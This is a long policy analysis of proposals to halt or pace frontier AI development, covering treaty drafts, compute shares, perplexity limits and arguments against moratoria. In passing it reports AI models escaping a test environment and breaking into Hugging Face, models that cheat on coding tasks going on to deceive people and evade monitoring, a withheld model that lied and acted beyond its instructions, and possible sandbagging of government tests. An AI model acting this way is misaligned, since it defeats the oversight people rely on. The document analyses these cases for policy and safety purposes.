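*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if governments waited until a model proved dangerous before ordering its developer to delete it, they would be too late. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. During training, developers also spread copies across many machines and repeatedly save the model's state. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival government that it had done so.

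Barnett also notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to monitor inference as well, on clusters far smaller than those used for training. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to build a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either.

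That wide definition creates a problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, none seemed able to speed up AI research very much. But in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect. By the draft's own reasoning, governments would then have to control inference as well as training. The easier version of the halt, in which everyone keeps today's products and inspectors look only for training runs, may not be possible for much longer.

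### Why research would have to stop too

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models even if compute were capped below the level developers commonly use today. Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no way to avoid a research ban.

Suppose 16 H100-equivalents is the right limit for an unmonitored cluster today. At the same rate of progress, three years later a cluster 27 times smaller could do the same work. That is about 0.6 of an H100, or two to six ordinary home computers. Governments would then have to monitor people's home computers or abandon the threshold. The authors doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

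Progress can also come in jumps. A study cited by Scher and colleagues estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

Hardware rules would miss much algorithmic research. Scher reports that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and the draft lets anyone own 16 without monitoring. The chip limits would still slow this research, because testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more chips.

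The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and distributed training, in which a developer trains one model across several sites. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or single-task robots, would remain legal. Scher thinks the penalties could include prison, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Even a tenth of today's effort would produce some progress, so the thresholds would have to keep falling, though more slowly.

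Nobody has yet settled exactly which research would be illegal. The draft names broad categories and leaves the technical body to define their boundaries, and Scher deliberately sets the question aside. A legislature that approved the agreement would therefore create an offence before anyone had defined its precise scope.

### Other designs for an international limit

The draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, an earlier proposal, also has two thresholds. Developers above a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safety regulations, and countries would ban the development, use and even possession of systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24. Taken literally, the ban would outlaw GPT-4 and every leading model since, so people would lose chatbots they already use. That would make it much harder to win voters' support for the treaty than for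 MIRI's draft. The treaty is looser in other respects. It doesn't ban research, relying instead on a yearly conference to review the moratorium threshold, and it leaves the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, first published in June 2025) describes a "pause button" and focuses mostly on how it would work. Manufacturers would build limits into chips, and some chips would need a renewable licence to keep working. Governments would keep a register of chips, control exports and cap production. A panel of experts would revise the threshold, perhaps whenever a new model matched an older one while using less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list the paper's threshold as 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists.

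One of their co-authors, Joep Meindertsma, founded PauseAI, a protest movement, in the Netherlands in 2023. PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under its proposal, developers could train general-purpose systems only if they could guarantee safety, and release them only after tests found no dangerous capabilities. This is formally a licensing scheme, but it might amount to a ban in practice.

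*New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a milder treaty. Developers above its threshold could continue training, but they would have to accept rigorous oversight, including audits of their models and information security.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, some of which set a threshold, ranging from 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10^27 in two others. By Epoch AI's estimates, a limit of 10^27 would not have stopped any model released so far. Countries could therefore agree on a narrow rule rather than a strict one, and it would need far fewer inspectors than the MIRI draft would.

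### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In mid-2025, they judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the admission in the version published in conference proceedings that July.

They describe a hypothetical route in six stages, which they do not present as a recommendation. First, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, promising among other things not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Each would also start to track its own chips. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third,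 they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth would be the long period of research, and in the sixth the world would build superintelligence safely.

Governments have already done most of what the early stages require with other weapons and technologies, and most of these stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. The third stage is the large step, because the two countries would move from sharing information to accepting limits. MIRI argues in reply that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, and that a frightening accident or growing public concern could change minds quickly. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the change in any particular year.

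A gradual approach also risks acting too late. Barnett warns that chips are spreading, methods are improving and developers are trying to automate their own research, and that nobody will be able to tell in advance when a halt has become impossible. Barnett therefore wants governments to take easier steps now that keep a halt possible. They would locate existing chips, stop chip-making equipment from spreading to more countries, fund research into monitoring, require developers to report their models' abilities, and start talks between the United States and China. These steps are the most feasible part of MIRI's programme because none of them requires a legislature to vote for a moratorium.

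### The costs, and the danger of abuse

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. Because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could react. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but thought that too many useful AI services would be lost.

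The main objection is that governments could abuse the powers they would need to enforce a halt. They would know where every large cluster was, approve or refuse training runs, and keep track of the people able to do AI research, who probably number in the tens of thousands. Scher's later list of 28 possible ways to check on research includes sting operations, lie detectors and software that monitors employees' work devices, though Scher notes that some may prove undesirable. A government could use such powers to silence a troublesome scientist or take control of an independent company.

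Scher and colleagues accept that the danger is real but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts some nuclear research. Shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency could limit misuse. The research ban would also spare most people from monitoring, because without it governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

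The strength of this argument depends on whether superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. A register of chips and researchers is a small burden to someone who expects it within a few years, but anyone who doubts that will see governments gaining real powers to prevent a speculative tyranny. The American precedents show that a government can hold such powers, but not that every member would use them with restraint, and China would have half the votes on the council. The draft protects whistleblowers and confidential information, and it lets a researcher's home country oversee interviews by foreign inspectors. But only governments can use its procedure for settling disputes. A scientist who thought the technical body had wrongly banned a project could ask it to change the rules, but the draft provides no independent court to hear an appeal.

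## The case for limiting the pace of development instead of banning training runs

A narrow rule and a worldwide halt would both ban training runs above a certain size. Many people at the leading AI companies want some way to slow down but think such a ban is the wrong tool. They would rather limit how fast developers make models more capable.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Willison (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance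 tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not say what the tools should be, how much development should slow, or who would decide that the time had come. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they did not want a pause.

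The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. One early count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, while xAI was absent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz gives these figures and praises the careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already due. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording played down the danger. The letter is good evidence that many employees want the means to slow down, but it shows little about which limits they would accept.

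Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, but does not want them to stop training. Amodei says they should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that today's models would make an extra year or two valuable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits.

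### Minimum shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed designs for a pace limit. Its all-inference pause is only a stopgap, and one possible replacement would divide up each company's computing power. At least 70% would have to serve outside customers, and at least 25% would have to go to safety research that the company publishes or to safety non-profits, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

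The rule would reduce a company's capability work roughly tenfold if the company now uses about half its computing power for research, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025. It would still allow large runs. With 5% of its chips, the New Carlisle site could pass 10^26 FLOP in about twelve weeks. The computing power available under the 5% limit would also grow as a company bought more hardware. If the company's total computing power rose 2.5-fold a year, it would have as much for capability work after two and a half years as it had before the rule. Regulators would therefore have to keep adjusting the shares, which the group wants them to do by regularly testing the companies' internal models.

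Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the chips reported as serving customers were doing so. They would also have to stop the company from training on customers' data or on AI-generated data it had bought, as under the all-inference pause. For the safety share, they would mostly check that the company had published its code and results. The group chose publication so that regulators would not have to separate safety research from capability research. If a company used this share to make its models stronger, its competitors would get the work it had paid for.

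Publication could make safety experiments less useful, because a company might keep its best methods out of them to avoid revealing those methods. The group would exempt code that reveals a model's design and let researchers ask auditors for other exemptions. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that a company misusing all of it would do little harm, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

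A company might also make its models do badly on the government's tests so that regulators have no reason to tighten the shares. The group expects auditors to catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

In its forecasts, the group assumes that published safety research would also improve capabilities, as if the company had another 5% for capabilities work. It expects a substantial slowdown, but mostly at lower levels of capability. It would prefer the slowdown to come later, when models are more dangerous and can help more with safety research.

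### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Another option is to let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train a new model and sell it immediately, but they could not use it to help build its successor until the nine months had passed. This would change how the companies work. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code that went into its own codebase.

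The AI Futures Project expects the rule to allow faster progress at first than the compute shares would, and slower progress at higher levels of capability. The public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, which would give society some time to react. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The rule's effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI helps only a little, the rule would burden companies little, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming have less reason to oppose it.

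Inspectors would need to know when each model finished training, and a company that updates its models continually could dispute the date. It would be harder to examine how the company was using its newest models internally and decide whether that use counted as AI research. Much of that research is ordinary programming, so a company could describe it as product work. The group thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares, although a minimum share for published safety research could accompany either.

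### A monthly limit on risk

The group would prefer a system that limits danger directly, if governments could run it well. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. If the average exceeded a set limit, the company would have to make its work safer or slow down.

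The suggested limit is about 1% per company per month. The group's example has three frontier companies and a period of 18 months between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If every company stayed exactly at the limit, the total risk would be:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

For illustration, the group supposes that the risk would be 75% at full speed and that the United States could lower it to about 40% at best while staying ahead of China. The group admits that a 40% limit is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

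Assessors would estimate the risk from how a company trains and monitors its models, what it plans to do if a model turns out stronger than expected, and who has the authority to withdraw a model that misbehaves. A company could lower its score by using a safer but less efficient method, and it could advance quickly if it had strong evidence of safety. Neither the compute shares nor the nine-month rule would reward such choices.

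A company could press the assessors to accept an optimistic estimate, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Bias in such a judgement is hard to prove, whereas a false report about which chips served customers is a matter of fact. The system might also neglect safety research that produces benefits only after several years. The group cites METR's existing risk reports as a model, but METR has not put a number on the risk, so the assessors would have little to build on.

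### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed pacing the frontier by a single measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which expresses pretraining loss in another form. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. With n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

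perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from text prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. The loss may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this way of measuring it explains the curve's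 shape.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They want limits even for AI that shares human goals, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

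Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they give no figure for this limit and do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Perplexity also has no built-in point at which a model overtakes people, so someone would have to decide which score corresponds to which degree of superiority.

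### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. The evidence included figures for four OpenAI models. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) lists these figures alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
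|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss. But these models are older, and OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since early 2026, so loss may explain more of the recent progress.

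According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also worries that companies under a limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could spend the time finding better training methods. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring.

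A company could also game the measure by making a strong model look like a poor predictor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a 2026 paper by Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work with the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it would give the correct token zero probability. An inspector would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, such as adding training data that worsens the score or training the model to predict something other than the next token. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to find out what it could do.

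Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem much closer to a common limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily prepare such a text.

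Larsen and colleagues would support a limit on perplexity but prefer other ways of pacing. They think reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models may already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would accumulate better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. To address this, they would also restrict work on pretraining methods, which brings back part of the research ban that makes MIRI's agreement so demanding.

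### Comparison with a training threshold

| Rule | What officials would have to establish | Inspectors inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | How many operations a run used | Helpful, but records from cloud companies provide a partial check |
| Minimum compute shares | What each group of chips was doing | Needed, unless whistleblowers and harsh penalties suffice |
| Nine-month rule | Which models helped with AI research | Needed to examine the models' work |
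| Perplexity limit | How well the pretrained model predicts a shared text | Needed to detect gaming |
| Monthly risk limit | How likely the company is to cause a catastrophe | Needed throughout |

A training threshold is the easiest of these to apply before a run starts. Perplexity reflects better pretraining methods as well as more computation, which is why a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks it is a better guide to pacing than compute alone (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The share of compute a company gives to each activity is also fairly easy to measure, at least if the company cooperates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, which it wants outside evaluators to monitor.

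Nearly all the pace limits depend on inspectors inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, and Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily. But giving inspectors access does not guarantee that anyone else can check their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. A pacing law would therefore have to specify what inspectors could show to officials, courts and the public.

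Pace limits have more industry support than a moratorium. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei expects some forms of cooperation between competitors to raise legal problems, so companies may need government help to coordinate.

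So far, however, this support is for pacing in general. The companies have not accepted the AI Futures Project's figures, and OpenAI has not named its first perplexity limit. A strict pace limit could restrict a company more than a narrow ban. Judging by McCandlish's disclosure, a ban at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. A rule that left only 5% of the company's computing power for capability work would have slowed all of them.

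## The case against any moratorium on training

John Villasenor made an early case against a moratorium in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which the Brookings Institution published soon after the 2023 open letter. Villasenor warned that a six-month ban would delay useful tools, have no force abroad and end in a dispute over whether to extend it. Villasenor also doubted that any American authority had the power to impose a ban, that officials could enforce it, or that anyone could define it without loopholes. Later opponents have added arguments about safety research, competition and state power, some of which apply to any training ban and others mainly to a worldwide halt.

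### Delayed benefits

Villasenor expected AI to help with drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education. Londoño (2026) gives a more recent example in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Stanford University researchers used AI to help make new viruses, which quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. Senator Bernie Sanders had cited this work as a reason to pause AI development. Londoño sees the viruses as a possible treatment for drug-resistant infections and thinks a pause would prevent more discoveries like this.

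*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to a pause in 1880 on electricity, which most later technologies depended on. But a training ban would leave all existing models running, and the Stanford team could keep its tools. A closer comparison would be a law that let existing power stations operate but banned building larger ones. The public would lose only what better models would have added, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP would still allow many of those models. The public would lose more under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, although MIRI's draft would still permit work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

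The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much larger claim about lost benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would extend this to 1,400 years, roughly what a person could expect with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the attempt kills everyone, building superintelligence raises average life expectancy when:

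(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

The calculation also counts only people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) because many people also care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed in exchange for a thousand-year life, and thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the focus on existing people was one part of a fuller view and not a position to adopt on its own.

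Even if only existing people count, the argument doesn't rule out a pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population, would die during a six-month delay. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, such a delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. In Bostrom's own models, waiting is often better, usually for less than ten years. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on how much safer researchers could make AI in the extra time.

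### Safety research without new frontier models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make safety research worse. Researchers need to test their methods on real systems and correct what goes wrong, and a pause would have left them with nothing stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and mostly produced theory, much of which Belrose considers useless or misleading. The methods that turned language models into helpful assistants came later, from work on the models themselves.

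Researchers have since learned a good deal from stronger models. In 2025, Anthropic discovered that models which cheat on programming tasks may also start to deceive people, and in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Londoño thinks testers should use the break-in to design safer test environments. Amodei, too, thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. But Anthropic's discovery and the break-in also count against Belrose's optimistic view that developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well, and that training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan a model formed to harm people.

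By 2026, several prominent safety researchers wanted more time with the models they had. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), written in a personal capacity by an Anthropic employee, treats the ability to hold back development as one of three things that safety requires, along with better safety methods and better estimates of risk. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that a company that stopped capability research could move those staff to alignment and to its products. Neither suggestion would make much sense if researchers had nothing left to learn from existing models.

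A ban on large runs alone would leave these models available for study. A ban that also covered small runs, as the all-inference pause does, would do more harm to safety research, because some experiments involve training a model in a new way to see how its behaviour changes. Belrose's objection is therefore stronger against the broader ban.

There is a case for waiting to pause. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn fastest once developers could build a superintelligence but before they released it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. But Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that governments would find a late pause harder to arrange than an early one. That seems plausible, since companies and armies would by then have more valuable systems to protect.

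Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that this rate can determine whether a developer is able to meet both a safety limit and a deadline. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and reach each level of capability no more than a year late. That gives it 30 months, instead of 18, to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. To stay within the risk limit, its safety research would have to make that AI about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. Gan relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, which imply that a company using all its computing power for safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, the required safety research would take about 17 of the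 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive, no schedule could satisfy both limits.

### A jump when the ban ends

A training ban does not stop factories from making chips. Belrose estimated in 2023 that computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years, or grow 16-fold in ten years. If governments lifted the ban all at once, developers could immediately use the extra hardware (a "hardware overhang"), and AI might improve too quickly for researchers to correct mistakes.

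Gan's model gives an idea of the size of the jump after a shorter pause. It assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, and that research speeds up with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. At any given level of capability, research is therefore twice as fast after a year's wait. Suppose the company pauses for a year just after building an AI that fully automates coding, then returns to its usual habits. It has the same amount of research left to do, so if T is the time in years from the start of the pause to the end of the work:

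2^T − 2^1 = 2^1.5 − 2^0, so T ≈ 1.94

After a year's pause, the work would take a little over 11 months instead of 18, so it would finish only about five months late. The most dangerous period would also be shorter, with faster progress. One commenter on Belrose's essay similarly expected progress to partly catch up after a pause. The jump in progress after the pause would be larger if engineers also found better training methods during it.

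After a year, however, the company would have four times as much computing power, so it could follow its original timetable using an eighth of its capacity for capability research instead of its usual half. A pace limit that took effect when the ban ended could require this. Gan suggests using the spare capacity for safety research. In one version, the company would serve no customers for two years, and customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. These figures illustrate the trade-off but are not forecasts, because they rest on the same untested judgements.

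Belrose thought a carefully planned exit was unlikely and expected politicians to lift a ban hastily as other countries caught up. That is a good reason to write the exit rules into the original law. Another commenter on the essay thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up institutions that would reduce the risk after it ended.

Some opponents expect AI development to collapse instead. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which a pause would frighten away and which might not return. Investment could collapse this way, but a sudden jump after the ban would then be less likely, because companies would have bought fewer chips during it. A large jump would require investors to keep paying for hardware while nobody could train on it, which they might do during a short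 ban, particularly if inference brought in enough money.

### Less careful developers

If some developers stop, others may take their place. Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would move to companies in countries without a pause, and that illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that safety takes money and time, and that a company that is ahead can spend more of both. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker, who writes about economics, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and so sees little reason to accept this danger now. The company Mechanize sponsored the article, though Decker says the views are independent.

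Decker was arguing against a voluntary pause by individual companies. A law that bound all the leading American companies would keep them from overtaking one another, but it wouldn't keep a foreign rival from overtaking them. Irving thinks even a voluntary pause could work if the company resumed training when others failed to join it. Companies might find pausing on these terms no harder than promising to stop once everyone else does, because that promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

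A narrow rule would still let smaller developers catch up with the leaders by using better methods. Londoño worries that this would weaken cybersecurity. In Londoño's view, defenders need the strongest models because attackers with slightly weaker ones can make up the difference with extra labour. During a ban, defenders would keep their present models while attackers gradually obtained equally good ones. This is a drawback of a narrow rule, and lowering the threshold would reduce the risk only from developers whom the law could reach.

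### Voluntary restraint

A ban would be unnecessary if companies could be trusted to hold back dangerous models themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision was probably expensive, because people had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

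OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so the decision is only weak evidence that a company would cancel a training run. OpenAI also set its own standard and could lower it under pressure from a rival. It still had strong new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more the week before.

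OpenAI acted on a problem it had found, but a company may not find every problem. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment and judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that reason will weaken as the models improve. A company's promise to withhold dangerous models is worth much less if it cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

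The leaders of these companies do not claim that separate decisions by each company are enough, and in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the whole industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Trump and his allies described the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The AI developer Ben Goertzel also distrusts the companies' appeal, as he makes clear in the title of *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). But if the critics are right about the companies' motives, that is a reason to rely less on voluntary restraint.

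### Incumbents and open models

A training ban could protect the companies that are already ahead. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, but nobody could legally train a rival with as much compute. Smaller companies could keep improving their models below the limit, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking, so a rule that restricts only the largest training runs might reduce the leaders' advantage.

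A limit of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, would prevent developers of the best open models from training successors of the same size, while companies with stronger closed models would keep their customers. Developers and users of open models are already worried about lesser restrictions. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that new American rules might ban open models, perhaps by accident, and argued that open development is safe and helps the economy. A letter of 24 July 2026 urged American policymakers to avoid premature limits on open models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft, which hosts it (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). Neither text is about a training moratorium, but many of the same people would probably oppose a low threshold.

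### State power and permanent bans

Belrose's deepest objection is to worldwide enforcement. A government strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might become a permanent tyranny, which Belrose considers a catastrophe comparable to human extinction. Bostrom shares some of this fear. The objection mostly does not apply to a narrow national rule, because a few inspectors at a few companies would not give a government control over the world's computers.

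Bostrom warns that a national moratorium that exempts military work could move frontier development into secret programmes, with less public oversight and more attention to weapons. The exemption could also make it easier for a small group to seize power. An international ban that covered armies could avoid these risks, but it would require the kind of inspections that Belrose fears. A national law without the exemption would avoid both the risks and the inspections, though defence officials would probably resist it.

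Opponents also fear that a temporary ban would never end. Bostrom suggests that each generation of officials might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and so postpone superintelligence indefinitely. Under a strict worldwide ban, no other country could end the delay by going ahead. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could bring them enormous benefits. Grace compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out your burning clothes in case you never get warm again.

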